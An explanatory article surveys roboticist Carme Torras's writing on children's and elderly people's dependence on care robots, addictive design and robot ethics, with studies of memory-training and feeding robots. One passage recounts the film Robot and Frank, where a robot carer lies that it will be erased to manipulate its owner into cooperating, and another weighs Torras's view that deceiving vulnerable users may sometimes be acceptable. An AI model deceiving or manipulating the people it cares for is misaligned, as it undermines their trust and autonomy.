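# Carme Torras on human dependence on robots and emotional attachment to machines

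## Carme Torras and her early warnings about robot nannies, 2007–2014

Carme Torras Genís (born in Barcelona in 1956) is a roboticist and novelist. Her research group builds robots that help people with reduced mobility or cognitive impairment dress, eat and exercise their memory. Since 2007 she has also warned about what people could lose when machines look after them, decide for them and keep them company, first in a novel and then in essays, interviews and lectures. She is a research professor at the Institut de Robòtica i Informàtica Industrial, a joint centre of the Spanish National Research Council (CSIC) and the Polytechnic University of Catalonia (UPC). According to a UPC biography, she has led her group there since 1997, and it has grown to more than fifty people.

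Torras came to robotics through neuroscience. After a mathematics degree in Barcelona, she took a job with a multinational company, found that she preferred research, and went to the University of Massachusetts at Amherst on a Fulbright grant. There the computational neuroscientist Michael Arbib supervised her master's thesis, a model of the nervous system of a crayfish, which has few enough neurons that its learning can be modeled. She told the journalist Bernat Puigtobella that she didn't have the laboratory she needed to continue this work, in an interview for *'Smart cities', tecnologia pensada per a les persones* (2014), an issue of the city council's magazine, Barcelona Metròpolis. So she turned to artificial intelligence and robotics, working at first on the movements and programming of industrial robots.

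Torras defines a social robot as an autonomous machine with a body and artificial intelligence that communicates with people to provide a service. An assistive robot helps people with physical or cognitive limitations, or their carers, with daily tasks. Roboethics is the branch of applied ethics that studies the good and bad effects of robots on individuals and society. Torras explains in *Teacher's Guide to 'Ethics in Social Robotics'* that the Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio introduced the word at the beginning of this century.

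Carmakers installed the first industrial robots for repetitive or dangerous work, often inside cages, and experts programmed them. In *Assistent(e)s robòtiqu(e)s*, a Catalan essay from 2015 or later, Torras writes that the demand for labour has since moved towards health and services. In *Social Robots*, Torras (2015) attributes part of that demand to ageing populations. She adds that manufacturers needed new markets, and that mechanics, electronics and computing had improved enough to open them. A robot in a kitchen has to be safe beside people, handle cloth and food that change shape in its grip, and learn from somebody who cannot program, such as a person who shows it how to beat an egg (Torras's example). Her institute took part in Paco-Plus, a European project in which a robot cleared a table and loaded the dishwasher. She notes that industrial robots took over jobs people regarded as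 men's, while assistive robots are moving into tasks that women have traditionally done. But she worries about the move into care because a machine that cares for people easily becomes involved with their feelings.

### La mutació sentimental

Torras began lecturing on this to lay audiences but failed to persuade them, because they saw robots as harmless toys, so she tried fiction instead. *La mutació sentimental* ("The Sentimental Mutation") won the Manuel de Pedrolo science-fiction prize in 2007 and came out in 2008. MIT Press published Josephine Swarbrick's English translation, *The Vestigial Heart*, in 2018. Torras has since based a university course on the novel.

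In Carme Torras's novel *The Vestigial Heart*, Celia, a present-day thirteen-year-old with an incurable illness, is cryogenically suspended and wakes about a hundred years later. People there grew up with artificial nannies, learned from robot teachers and now share work and leisure with humanoids. Each has a personal robot that meets every need and keeps discomfort away, and the *Publishers Weekly* review describes the result as "widespread emotional and psychological atrophy". "Emotional masseuses" help clients recover lost sensations. Schools teach pupils to run search programs rather than to think, and companies erase employees' memories to protect intellectual property, according to the publisher's description in IEEE RAS's *RAS Member in the News*. The robot manufacturer Dr Craft trusts his robot Alpha+ more than his wife or daughter.

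The novel opens with a quotation from the philosopher Robert C. Solomon's book *The Passions* that supplies its main idea: the relationships we construct shape us in turn. Solomon had in mind relationships with parents, teachers and friends. Torras extends the idea to robots because people now construct relationships with them too. One of her characters argues that robots that serve as slaves make their owners despotic, robots that entertain make them brainless, and efficient robots spoil people by doing everything for them, including making decisions. Another replies that robots can stimulate people and foster their creativity, so the debate is not entirely one-sided. The "mutation" of the title is a gradual change in which people develop some capacities at the expense of others, and Torras leaves readers free to see some of it as an improvement.

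Solomon's idea may not extend to robots. In a relationship between people, both have wishes of their own and each sometimes has to give way. A personal robot also adapts, but its maker designed it to adapt to its owner, and Craft wants his robots to do so within days. Torras could answer that this one-sided adaptation is what would shape the owner. To support that answer, she needs to explain what people learn from meeting resistance, and she does so for children.

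### Empathy and the robot nanny

In 2010 the journal *Interaction Studies* published *The crying shame of robot nannies*, by two researchers at the University of Sheffield, along with commentaries, one of them by Torras. Sharkey and Sharkey (2010) surveyed the childcare robots that companies in Japan and South Korea were developing or already selling, and asked what would happen to a small child whose parents left it almost entirely in a robot's care. They argued that the child would at best form an insecure attachment, and at worst might develop something like reactive attachment disorder, in which children either fail to respond to other people or attach themselves indiscriminately to anyone.

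In *Robbie, the pioneer robot nanny*, Torras (2010) took the Sheffield side but still accepted robots in the nursery, a reservation that commentators on her work tend to omit. She wrote that they could entertain and watch over children as television sets and security cameras do, and that they even had some advantages over human nannies, since they do not come and go or lie to parents. She objected to selling them as "emotional surrogates", because machines would then enter "the intimate circle of human feelings" for the first time. One girl in her novel clearly suffers from the attachment disorder that the Sharkeys describe.

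By the time of the Barcelona Metròpolis interview she had an argument that does not depend on anyone falling ill. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Children learn emotions by seeing them in others, and they acquire empathy from people who respond emotionally to what they do.
2. A child who has a robot for a slave never has to negotiate with it, as he would when playing with other children.
3. So a child who plays only with a robot lacks the emotional feedback that produces empathy, and in the long run this could harm his relationships.

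There is good evidence that children learn empathy from responsive people. Sharkey and Sharkey, drawing on attachment research, write that when a mother reflects her baby's distress in her own face, the baby begins to form a representation of what it is feeling, and from there comes to understand the feelings of others. They also cite a study of children aged three to five in home-based day care. Those with a focused and responsive carer had levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, similar to those of children whose mothers looked after them at home. Cortisol tests on children in group settings, where carers gave them less focused attention, suggested more stress. All this evidence concerns adults who look after small children. Torras is talking mostly about play, so she has to assume that playmates teach something similar, which is plausible.

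Her claim about obedience is different, because robots don't have to be obedient. A manufacturer could build one that insists on taking turns or walks off when a child hits it, though it is unclear whether parents would pay for it. In the years before the debate, several teams observed how children treat robots. Kahn and colleagues (2006) gave preschoolers Sony's robot dog AIBO and a stuffed dog, and coded 2,360 interactions. When asked about the two, the children described them in much the same way. About two-thirds credited AIBO with mental states, and the figures for the stuffed dog were similar. But they mistreated the stuffed dog 184 times and AIBO only 39 times, and they approached AIBO more warily and with more give and take. This is some evidence against the idea that robots turn children into little despots, since the children were gentler with the robot, which reacted to them, than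 with the stuffed dog.

Other findings fit Torras's warnings better. Tanaka and colleagues (2007) placed a small humanoid robot, QRIO, in a day care centre for five months. The toddlers hugged it, looked after it, touched it more than they touched a teddy bear or a static toy robot, and came to treat it as one of themselves. They soon lost interest when the researchers had it perform a fixed dance routine, but wanted more when a pat on the head made it giggle. Melson and colleagues (2009) introduced children to the robot dog AIBO and a living dog. The children gave orders to AIBO as readily as to the living dog, and over 60 per cent attributed mental states, sociality and moral standing to the robot.

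So children do bond with robots, even crude ones, because the robots respond to them. None of these experiments measured whether the children end up with less empathy. Sharkey and Sharkey concede that they have no direct experimental support for the harm they fear, and that it would be unethical to have robots raise children to get it. The studies are also old. The childcare robots of 2010 understood simple commands but could not really converse, so the figures are a poor guide to how a child would take to a machine that talks well.

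The argument is weakest where it assumes that children would play only with a robot. Petters, Waters and Schonbrot (2010), in *Strange carers*, one of the other commentaries, expected that even where robots did part of the caring, children would bond with the humans, and that the quality of the human care would decide how they developed. Bryson, in *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage*, compared robots to television. She predicted that manufacturers would undersell their robots as toys or monitors to avoid liability for damaged children, and that most parents would use them to supplement their own care. In their reply, *Robot nannies get a wheel in the door*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2010) admitted that they had deliberately chosen the extreme case, as engineers load a system until it breaks and then work backwards to find where the trouble began. They accepted Bryson's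 account of the marketing but were not reassured, because a robot that enters the house as a toy can take over more of the minding with every upgrade.

Torras is less exposed to these objections than the Sharkeys are, because she had already accepted robots as a complement to human care. But the objections do make her argument depend on how much time a child spends with a robot. An hour after school takes away little practice with other people, while a robot that fills every afternoon might take away a good deal, and nobody in the debate could say how much was too much. Bryson, though the chief sceptic, offers the best reason to think that moderate use could matter. Robots are more predictable than people, and some children may come to prefer them for that reason, much as some now prefer animals or books, and may keep the preference for life. If so, even a child with plenty of playmates could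 lose practice with them, because he may stop seeking them out. Bryson suggested looking for the effect among people who would rather play online games against a computer than against other people, and added that machine company might equally well give some children stability and confidence.

### Extend or replace

The magazine interview shows the rest of Torras's thinking in this period. The issue's files are dated 27 March 2014, and Urenio Watch's *Smart cities, technology with people in mind* described it as the latest issue on 14 April 2014. Torras refers to the 2013 world congress of robotics as the last one, so the interview took place between that congress and the issue's publication.

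She judges a robot by whether it extends the person who uses it or replaces them. She asks whether we want machines that do the work and leave humans in a corner, or machines that stimulate us and make us grow. The Catalan essay similarly distinguishes two kinds of bond. Artificial retinas, exoskeletons and telepresence extend our bodies and our autonomy, but it is an open question whether living with robot butlers, nannies and teachers will strengthen our minds and social habits or let them weaken.

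Her standard bad example is the Tamagotchi, a hugely popular toy that emulated a living creature and that children had to feed every day to keep alive. In the Barcelona Metròpolis interview she calls it an artefact that contributes nothing and creates "a useless dependence". Torras had already used it in 2010 to show how little it takes to make a child attached. That year she quoted Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relations with computers, as saying that we become attached to machines by nurturing them. A robot nanny reverses the roles by nurturing the child, and Torras suspected that the consequences might be stronger. The Tamagotchi does not fit her test neatly, however, because it replaces nobody. She objects that the child comes to depend on it and gets nothing in return, which suggests that the test contains two questions, one about what ability the user gains and one about what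 the user loses through the attachment.

School robotics kits meet both criteria. In the First Lego League, a worldwide competition, children aged six to sixteen work in teams, with some designing the robot, others programming it and others handling the sensors. They learn physics and mathematics, and they also have to negotiate with one another, which Torras fears they would not have to do with a robot playmate.

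Her third example comes from the novel. Dr Craft sells robots tailored to their owners, but he misses the friction that such robots remove. He wants a "creativity prosthesis", a device that would warn him whenever he fell into a familiar line of thought and point out promising alternatives. Torras approves of a machine that questions its user like this. Still, a device that picks out promising alternatives has already done part of the creative work, and whether it extends Craft's creativity or replaces it depends on how much it leaves for him to find. Surgery raises a similar difficulty. Torras prefers medical robots that operate more precisely than humans to robots with ambitions of their own, and her Catalan essay counts the surgeon's improved dexterity as an amplified human capacity. That holds while a surgeon guides the instrument. If the robot operates alone, the patient benefits but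 the surgeon's skill goes unused, so the test gives no clear result until someone specifies whose abilities count.

If humans fail the test, she told Puigtobella, the danger is that they become robots, confining what they do to the simulated world in which robots operate, rather than that the machines revolt. She thought she could see early signs of this in young people who juggle several streams of stimuli, whose reflexes get quicker but who lose some of their capacity to go deeply into one problem. Even new researchers in her own field, she said, often "lose the physical sense" of what they are doing because the machines produce such precise graphs and the algorithms such automatic answers. This is a senior scientist's impression of her juniors, of a kind older scientists have often had; measurements of skill loss came later, with other tools.

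Torras firmly believes that robots should serve people. Some of her colleagues hope to build a machine that organises itself and sets its own goals, which they consider the only full artificial intelligence. Torras sees little sense in encouraging this without asking what happens afterwards. She thinks robots should have duties but not rights, and that the law has to settle whether the engineer, the company or the user is responsible for the harm robots cause.

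This conflicts somewhat with her worry about slaves. If a robot exists to serve, but one that merely obeys makes its owner a despot, then a good robot must sometimes refuse or contradict the person it serves. The two demands are compatible if the robot does so for a purpose people have chosen, as when a user like Craft asks in advance for a machine that will argue. Torras's view of choice is consistent with this. She says we cannot easily control how we react to stimuli, but we can choose which stimuli we receive and "by which robots we want to be shaped". Craft's business in the novel rests on the same premise, except that he chooses what reaches his customers in order to control what they feel.

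Torras wants an informed public to judge which robots to accept. Companies will sell whatever suits them, so users must learn to tell what is good for them, "whether we are talking about a doll or a butler". In 2010 she had put the first duty on researchers, since they have the information first. This remedy has a gap for robot nannies, because the parent chooses the robot and the child lives with the effects. Sharkey and Sharkey collected customer comments about a talking Hello Kitty robot, though they could not authenticate any of them. In one, a parent who worked at home reported with delight that her little boy hardly talked to her any more.

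## Delegated decisions and addictive design, 2015–2020

By 2017 Torras worried about adults as well as children, and about phones, social networks and computer games as well as robots. In *Les xarxes i els robots esdevenen 'socials'* (2017), a post for the cultural website of Barcelona's provincial council, she argued that these technologies differ in kind from earlier machines. Factory machinery took over heavy, repetitive work, and household appliances gave people free time, but the new technologies affect how people relate to one another and so "enter the sphere of emotions and feelings". In *Science-Fiction*, a 2020 essay for the Catalan journal IDEES, she added that decision-making also used to belong to humans alone.

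The telephone and the television entered people's relationships long before that, and Torras's own teacher's guide traces the trouble with loving an artificial creature back to an 1816 story by E. T. A. Hoffmann. Her claim is easier to defend if it is about machines that take part in a relationship. A telephone carries whatever a friend says, whereas a social network selects which friends a user hears from, and a companion robot produces its own replies. Even so, one of her examples doesn't fit. A work laptop that records when and where its owner is most productive, and shares this without consent, can spy on its owner without the owner feeling anything for it.

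In *Social Networks and Robot Companions* (2018), an essay for the University of Valencia's journal Mètode, Torras calls the situation "a worldwide experiment without any prior impact study". She concedes that technology has usually run ahead of research on its social effects, but says new products now become part of daily life almost at once. In her guide, she applies the point to robot nannies. The Sharkeys had ruled out a long-term trial of robot childcare as unethical, and Torras warns that market pressure could lead incautious customers to run the same trial, uncontrolled, in their own homes.

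The word "experiment" may make the spread of smartphones sound more careful than it was. An experimenter keeps a comparison group and records the results, but most people acquired a smartphone within a few years, leaving few people to compare them with. Still, the lack of a prior study shows only that nobody knew what the effects would be. To show that they are bad, Torras needs further arguments, and she offers one about delegation and one about addiction.

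Torras thinks it reasonable to imagine several futures and argue about them where scientists cannot predict reliably. Her novel *Enxarxats* ("Networked", 2017) deals with influencers' persuasion techniques, robots that help in classrooms, computer games with a civic purpose and the emotional problems of people who spend too long with mechanical companions. It also features an avatar, built from a person's online posts, that offers a kind of digital immortality. The real services Eternime and Eter9 were already proposing to collect a user's thoughts, stories and memories and create a double that would go on chatting after the user's death. An appendix to the novel summarizes and links to articles for further reading.

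### Handing over decisions

In the 2017 post, a patient delegates every decision to the robot looking after him because he believes it cares about his wellbeing. In the 2018 essay, the patient is an elderly person with mild cognitive impairment (memory or reasoning loss beyond normal ageing that leaves people largely able to manage daily life). This strengthens the example because such a person is less likely to notice the mistake and less able to take the decisions back. In CIT UPC's *Interview with Carme Torras*, from around 2020, Torras told a wider public that it is "very dangerous" for elderly people or children to believe that a robot is concerned about them.

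Torras wants machines to do what they do better and faster, while people keep the tasks that call for creativity, empathy or experience of life. In an undated interview with Mètode, she remarked that nobody remembers telephone numbers any more, and she seemed untroubled by it. She does worry about people who stop choosing. She told CIT UPC that part of the digital divide is between those who use the internet to learn and those who settle for whatever the system offers first.

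In Torras's example, a person wrongly believes that a robot cares about them, so they trust its judgement without good reason and give up control by letting it decide everything. She does not separate these three problems, but each can occur without the others and needs its own safeguard.

Torras says that several countries have approved ethical codes for robots, and that a common guideline is to make robots no more "human" than necessary. She presents this guideline as an attempt to solve the delegation problem. A robot without an expressive face or a show of affection gives its user less reason to believe, falsely, that it cares. But according to the guide, people who know they are talking to a machine still tend to respond as if it had some sort of consciousness, so plain design may weaken that belief without removing it.

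Trust is a separate matter, because someone who cares can still be wrong, as when a devoted son gets his father's dose wrong. The user needs to know what the robot can and cannot do. Torras's guide describes a case from the psychologist Roddy Cowie in which a robot's face and voice give the impression that it cares, and the user gradually comes to rely on it for help it cannot provide. The guide lists a model of its own capabilities among the virtues of a good artificial companion. A robot with such a model could warn its user that it cannot call a doctor. Torras does not discuss the harder case of a robot that earns its user's trust without seeming to care, by being right about his pills every day for a year. That user may still end up letting the robot decide everything.

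People's control over robots therefore needs protection however their trust arose. The guide cites a South Korean charter that requires that a human always be able to take over from the robot. It also borrows three designs from the ethicist Jason Borenstein and the roboticist Ronald Arkin for robots that subtly influence, or "nudge", their users: the user selects the preferences, or can change the default settings, or faces certain alarms and limits that nobody can switch off. None of these helps a person who is content to let the robot decide. The robot would have to hand some decisions back to him, by asking which shirt he wants or whether he feels like going out, and a relative or nurse would have to check from time to time which decisions he still makes. Too many questions could exhaust him, and how much to hand back depends on his state of mind, which Torras notes in *Assistive Robotics*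 is difficult to evaluate and changes over time.

Torras also considers who is really deciding when a robot makes decisions for its user. She imagines a dieter who sets his robot to distract him from eating between meals, or to remind him how ashamed he will be later. He has delegated a decision, but for his own purpose. A health service could program the same behaviour to save money, and a company or a political party could do so for its own ends. A user who has handed over every decision cannot tell whose purpose the robot serves.

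Torras recommends the film *Robot and Frank* (2012) for its realism. Frank is a retired jewel thief whose mind is failing, and his son buys him a robot carer to avoid having to watch over him all the time. Frank grows attached to the robot and comes to trust it. It persuades him to look after his health by telling him that its memory will be wiped if it fails. Later it admits that it said this only to make him cooperate, and that it does not mind being erased. Frank now knows the truth, but he remains attached to the robot and is reluctant to erase its memory. This suggests that honesty about the machine, which the codes propose as a safeguard, may come too late once a bond has formed.

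The film fits the last step of her argument less well, because Frank does not hand over his decisions. He discovers that the robot has no objection to theft, teaches it to pick locks and plans burglaries with it, and the robot goes along because the planning keeps his mind active. By Torras's test of whether a machine extends or replaces its user, the robot extends Frank, though only in burglary. Her fears apply better to his son. *Robotic assistants* (Torras, 2018), the slides for a talk at the European Research Council, lists as one route to isolation relatives who avoid their responsibilities once a robot takes care of someone.

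### Addiction for profit

In the Mètode essay, Torras approaches addiction through computer games. She quotes an industry figure that an American of 21 has spent an average of 10,000 hours playing them, which she compares to five years of full-time work. The computer scientists Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish put such hours to use in their game ESP, in which players saw a picture and typed the names of the objects in it as fast as they could. When players' answers matched, they scored and the game gained a reliable label for the picture. Players supplied an average of 233 labels an hour, in sessions that averaged 91 minutes. Time limits, levels and scoreboards kept them playing. The game led to Google's picture-labelling technology. Torras then asks whether it is acceptable to design games or technology to create addiction and profit from it.

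ESP is a weak example of the harm she has in mind, since an hour and a half at a game is not an addiction and the players presumably enjoyed themselves. Torras also admires games that motivate players in similar ways for a good cause. In Evoke, for example, players complete challenges on hunger or clean water and draw on "superpowers" like courage and collaboration, though she adds that few games of this kind have achieved measurable results. Her objection must therefore be that users can no longer stop when they want to and that the company gains from this, rather than to the techniques themselves.

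Torras words the question differently in different places. The guide asks whether designers may build robots to generate *reliance*, an online course page based on the novel, *session 1*, uses *addiction*, and her Mètode essay refers to "addiction and dependence". The answer depends on the word, because a robot that dresses people who cannot dress alone is useless unless they can rely on it. The guide says that addiction goes beyond the dependence that is inevitable in a technological society. It also quotes Gianmarco Veruggio's warning that addiction to robots could be more dangerous than addiction to television, the internet or video games, and explains that robots reach into more areas of daily life.

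Torras counters the hope that companies will restrain themselves with a remark by Núria Oliver, then scientific director of Telefónica's research division. In *Nothing in excess; including technology*, a 2015 interview on barcelona.cat, Oliver said that "technology is designed to be addictive, otherwise companies would not make money", and that a great deal of research goes into video games, Facebook and WhatsApp. She also expected technology to bring large benefits to medicine and education. She advised moderation, suggesting that people ask themselves before picking up the phone whether they need it or are merely bored.

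This deserves some weight as the word of an insider, but Oliver offers little evidence for it. She says, without giving a source, that 78 per cent of American adults report becoming anxious without their mobile phone. Even if the figure is right, people who keep their maps, messages and family photographs on one device have good reason to be anxious without it, whatever its designers intended. Her claim is also too broad. It applies to companies that earn more the longer people look at a screen, but a care home that buys one of the simple feeding arms Torras described to Mètode, at about 7,000 euros, pays the same however fond of it the residents become.

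Torras notes, without endorsing the view, that some would argue business competition and public education will lead to products that satisfy both companies and users, and she refers the reader to *The Invisible Heart* (2001), a novel about economics by Russell Roberts. This argument holds where buyers can recognise a harmful product and buy a different one, as the care home can. It is weaker for addictive products, because the users they harm most are the least able to stop using them. Leaving a social network also means leaving friends behind, and where advertisers pay, the users are not the customers. Competition may then make addiction worse, because a company that makes its product easier to put down loses users' time, and therefore income, to its rivals. Public education helps people more before they start than afterwards, since most smokers already know that smoking is bad for them.

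On phones and networks, then, Oliver's argument is stronger, though her remedy leaves users to resist products that, by her account, skilled people have designed to defeat them. Neither view covers dependence that nobody planned. Torras's slides describe a "lotus eater" problem, in which living with robots becomes so easy that human relationships seem too hard. A robot could have this effect simply by being good company. The South Korean charter deals with such cases better than Torras's question does, because it directs manufacturers to minimise the risk of addiction, intended or not. She was still putting the question to audiences years later, in her slides (Torras, 2024).

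### The novel as a textbook

Torras told Mètode that nobody can limit technological development, because "everything that can be done will be done", and that she therefore responds with education. In the IDEES essay she calls legal regulation necessary but education at every level even more important. She wants users as well as engineers to learn. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day, after it picked up racist and sexist remarks from Twitter users, and Torras concluded that programs that learn from the public shift responsibility from programmers to users. This conclusion somewhat understates Microsoft's responsibility, since the company chose to let strangers teach Tay.

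Her main contribution is a university course on *The Vestigial Heart*. An editor at MIT Press suggested that she add teaching materials to the translation, and she wrote an appendix of 24 questions, an online guide for six to eight sessions and a presentation of 100 slides. Teachers get the materials free, but somebody has to buy the novel. The course has six topics, with four questions on each:

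- designing the "perfect" assistant
- robot appearance and emotion
- robots in the workplace
- robots in education
- human–robot interaction and human dignity
- social responsibility and robot morality

Torras left out military robots and robot consciousness, which other courses already covered. By 2020 lecturers in engineering, philosophy and business administration had used the materials, mostly in Spain and the United States, and there was a Catalan version for secondary schools.

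The evidence that this kind of teaching works is thin. Torras writes that materials based on science fiction "have proven very effective in engaging students", and cites Burton, Goldsmith and Mattei, who had taught such a course seven times at two American universities. She quotes their view, based on their teaching experience, that fiction lets students discuss emotionally charged issues without making the discussion personal. That is believable, and engagement is worth having, but Torras cites no comparison of whether these students go on to design less addictive products than engineers who never took the course.

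One of the questions on education is where the boundary lies between helping and creating dependency. A class would begin with a scene where Celia, the girl from the present, persuades her schoolmate Xis to go out without her robot, ROBix, which Xis says "always has to know where I am". High above the ground, with only a pole between her and the drop, Xis panics and begs for ROBix, while Celia, who grew up without a robot, stays calm. Most students would probably say that ROBix has harmed Xis.

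The guide then gives a contrasting case from the Sharkeys, in which a robot could stop a child from running into heavy traffic. Hardly anyone would want the robot to do nothing, but one that prevents every fall and scrape keeps the child from learning a sense of danger, so the class has to decide which risks it should allow. The next example is Celia's adoptive mother, who wants the tutor to train the girl and the robot as a team so that the robot covers up the girl's flaws. Students could defend her by pointing out that glasses do something similar. The last example is the Tamagotchi, which Torras had earlier used to illustrate useless dependence. According to the guide, caring for such a toy may be good for a child as play.

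Torras supplies no answer, and says that the aim is not to unify students' views. A class might decide to judge the robot by what the child can do when it is away. ROBix fails by that standard, although Torras wrote the scene and could have made Xis braver. The standard suits children, whose abilities are still growing. It suits people with cognitive impairment much less, because they may lose the ability to dress themselves whatever the robot does, and may be left half dressed if it holds back so that they can practise.

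## Dignity and attachment in robots for elder care, 2021–2024

By 2021 Torras's own group was testing a robot that trained people with failing memories, so it had to decide how much help the robot should withhold. In *Presente y futuro de los robots asistenciales*, her inaugural address to Spain's Royal Academy of Engineering, Torras (2024) presents this robot and an arm that feeds people who cannot feed themselves. She describes both as products of co-design, in which engineers develop a robot with the patients, carers and clinicians who will use it.

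### A robot that lets patients make mistakes

The group built the memory-training robot with the Fundació ACE, a Barcelona centre for Alzheimer's disease and other dementias. Patients in its day centres put numbered or lettered pieces in order on a board while a therapist encourages them and gives hints. Each therapist looks after more than ten patients, so help comes slowly. Torras would like every patient to have a robot, with the therapist going from board to board like a chess master playing simultaneous games.

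A neurologist, a therapist and a social worker from the foundation helped write the specification. The team found that the first version of the robot was much slower than a human therapist and that patients were likely to lose interest sooner. The trouble was that these patients hesitate, pick up a piece and look at the therapist for some small sign of approval before they put it down, whereas the robot commented only once the piece was on the board. The engineers fitted the board and pieces with radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags so that the robot could identify the piece a patient had lifted even when a hand hid it from the cameras. They also gave the robot a tablet with expressive eyes so that it could react when patients looked up.

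In AIhub's *Interview with Guillem Alenyà* (2021), Torras's former doctoral student and frequent co-author explains that the robot first encourages the patient and then gives hints, such as pointing to three pieces that include the right one. He says of patients that "we want them to make mistakes". In *Introducing CARESSER*, Andriella, Torras and colleagues (2022) base this approach on a theory that people learn best when a task is neither boringly easy nor frustratingly hard. Withholding help that the patient can do without is also a sensible precaution against dependence.

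The team first recorded a therapist working with 22 patients who had mild dementia or mild cognitive impairment, then combined these records with the therapist's knowledge of each patient to build a simulated patient. The robot practised on this simulation to learn how much help each person needed, then ran the exercises with the real patients by itself. It kept their performance steadier than the therapist had, and its choices of help came to match the therapist's preferences. But the patients had already done such exercises with the therapist, so that earlier practice may explain some of the steadiness.

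Torras told the academy that the patients, all over seventy, accepted the robot completely. But *Robótica asistencial*, her 2023 essay in a volume on loneliness, says that this phase tested only how well the robot adapted in the short term, and that a longer phase was still to come. Acceptance in a short pilot does not rule out dependence. Patients who enjoy the robot may become less willing to attempt the board without it. To find out, the team would have to take the robot away after some months and watch what the patients do.

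### Nine patients and a spoon

*Visiting Parc Sanitari Pere Virgili* (Barrué, 2021) describes a visit Torras led in October 2021 to a Barcelona hospital that specialises in geriatric and palliative care. Half its inpatients need help eating. Staff cannot keep up, so they call on relatives, who have little time at midday. Patients with dysphagia (difficulty swallowing) suffer most when meals are rushed. The managers were shown several prototypes and chose the feeding robot.

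Barrué, Suárez and colleagues (2024), in *NYAM*, describe what came of this. They started from Obi, a feeding arm already on sale, and added a depth camera, a loudspeaker and a screen. The hospital's ethics committee made them add a stop button as well. They then compared three versions:

- one that offered a spoonful when the patient pressed a button
- one that fetched food when the patient looked at it and offered it when the patient's mouth opened
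- one that did the same but also had a moving face, spoke, and tried to regain the patient's attention if he stopped eating

Nine patients took part, three with each version, and each had an afternoon snack with the robot on five consecutive days. In the talking version, 57 of 261 spoonfuls required some prompting, 39 of them for a single patient. Barrué and colleagues conclude that better social behaviour is "imperative" if such robots are to work and be accepted, which is a strong conclusion to draw from three patients. In their clearest comparison, one patient was distracted for a long time without prompts and another for a shorter time with them, and the researchers say only that the prompts "possibly" made the difference.

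*Relational autonomy with robots* (Vallès-Peris, Barrué and Alenyà, 2026) gives a fuller account of the same pilot. An ethnographer sat in on meals and interviewed all nine patients. No one choked or vomited, but custard ran off the spoon. The three versions made no noticeable difference to the meals. Setup took about twenty minutes, sometimes forty-five, and patients then needed at least ten minutes to eat half to three-quarters of a yogurt. Yet they were cheerful and said the robot was good for their autonomy and wellbeing.

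Some of the cheer may have come from having company. Seven or more people sometimes crowded into the room, and once a hospital director came to greet a patient who usually spent the day alone. In ordinary use, a feeding robot would reduce the number of visitors. When the interviewer asked one man what he would tell other patients, he said that eating by themselves, if they could, was better than anything else. He then said that he did not like the robot and, a moment later, that he had liked everything.

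The pilot also left out many of the people who might need the robot most. Barrué and colleagues expect it to help patients with cognitive problems, who forget that they are in the middle of a meal, but the hospital excluded anyone with dementia. It also excluded patients with "dysphasia", a language disorder, which may be a misprint for dysphagia. The team did not test the device for switching between spoon, fork, drinking tube and napkin, which Torras presents as one of the improvements that staff and patients suggested. In *Robots in healthcare*, the abstract of a lecture at Aarhus University, Torras (2024) says that sixty volunteer patients were among those who helped to develop the arm, so the group evidently consulted more people than took part in the pilot. PTI+ Neuro-Aging's *AI Eat*, the project's web page, describes the arm as an experiment, not a commercial product.

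Dependence also means something different here than in memory training. These patients already relied on others for every meal, and the robot would let them rely on a machine instead. One 74-year-old, who could not lift a full bottle of water, said his concern was that the person feeding him should be comfortable. A machine would relieve him of that worry, but he would lose the company of the people who feed him, whose individual habits amused him.

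### Dignity and the right to refuse

In *Ethics of Social Robotics*, a review for robotics researchers, Torras sorts the ethical issues into eight categories. Five concern the person and the robot: human dignity, human autonomy, robot transparency, emotional bonding, and privacy and safety. The other three, justice, freedom and responsibility, concern society as a whole.

In Torras's practical view of human dignity, robots should inform people, consult them, leave them in control and never handle them as objects. A robot must therefore tell people and ask them before touching them or imposing a behaviour on them. Misunderstanding can hurt people as much as unexpected contact, for example when a robot misreads someone's mood and fails to call for help. Torras borrows a comparison with lie detectors, which people trusted even though they were much better at stigmatising the innocent than at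 finding the guilty.

The button version of the feeding robot does well by this standard because the arm stays still until the patient presses. The talking version is more doubtful because, if its other prompts fail, it announces that it will move closer without asking for consent, and a patient who has stopped eating may not want any more. Other patients stopped because they were watching television or talking to relatives and roommates. Barrué and colleagues accept that the robot should learn to recognise conversation. In *Robòtica assistencial*, a 2023 essay that imagines care in 2033, Torras describes a feeding arm that waits whenever the user closes his mouth or talks to his neighbour.

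Torras also defends a patient's right to refuse treatment, even when a robot has detected a health problem, and the right to deal only with humans. She admits that the second right is hard to put into practice. In a hospital, a patient can refuse the feeding arm only if someone is free to feed him, so he could not use this right in a hospital that bought the arms to employ fewer carers.

Sometimes, though, a robot can protect a person's dignity better than a human can. In the essay about 2033, several people ask whether a robot could take them to the toilet or shower them, because they find it embarrassing to have relatives or carers do it. Torras's principle seems to require that they have this choice too.

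In discussing autonomy, Torras largely returns to protection, addiction and nudging, but she adds that robots can influence people more than phones or watches do, because they can follow their users around and their physical presence is more persuasive. One of her examples is a robot that draws a parent's attention away from work to a child who has been watching television for hours. She asks whether we would be obliged to build robots that could make people behave more justly, if this were ethically acceptable. Her question leaves open whether such steering is acceptable, which is the point in dispute.

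The ethnography makes her emphasis on control look incomplete. Patients in the pilot could not choose the snack, how long the test lasted or how many people watched, yet they said that the robot supported their autonomy. Vallès-Peris and colleagues explain this by *relational autonomy*, the view that people become able to act through the people and things they depend on. For someone who needs help with almost everything, autonomy then depends on whether he can trust this network, which in the pilot included the robot. This is a persuasive account of what the patients said, but it is too forgiving as a standard for judging robots, because a patient could lose every choice he had and still be content with his carers and machines. Asking, as Torras does, who was asked and who can say no would reveal that loss.

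### Deception and attachment

For Torras, transparency means that users can understand what a robot is and what it does. She endorses the principle that designers should not deceive vulnerable users and should make it plain that a robot is a machine. But she writes that deception may be acceptable if it benefits the person deceived and does not betray their trust, conditions that researchers have to investigate in practice. She objects more firmly to robots that "impersonate human agency" by acting as though they had beliefs, wishes or intentions.

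The exception needs careful handling in elder care. People with dementia may be the easiest to comfort with a pretence and the least able to say afterwards whether they mind, so a lack of complaints is not enough to establish "no betrayal of trust". A more demanding test would be whether the patient would have agreed to the pretence if told about it while still able to judge.

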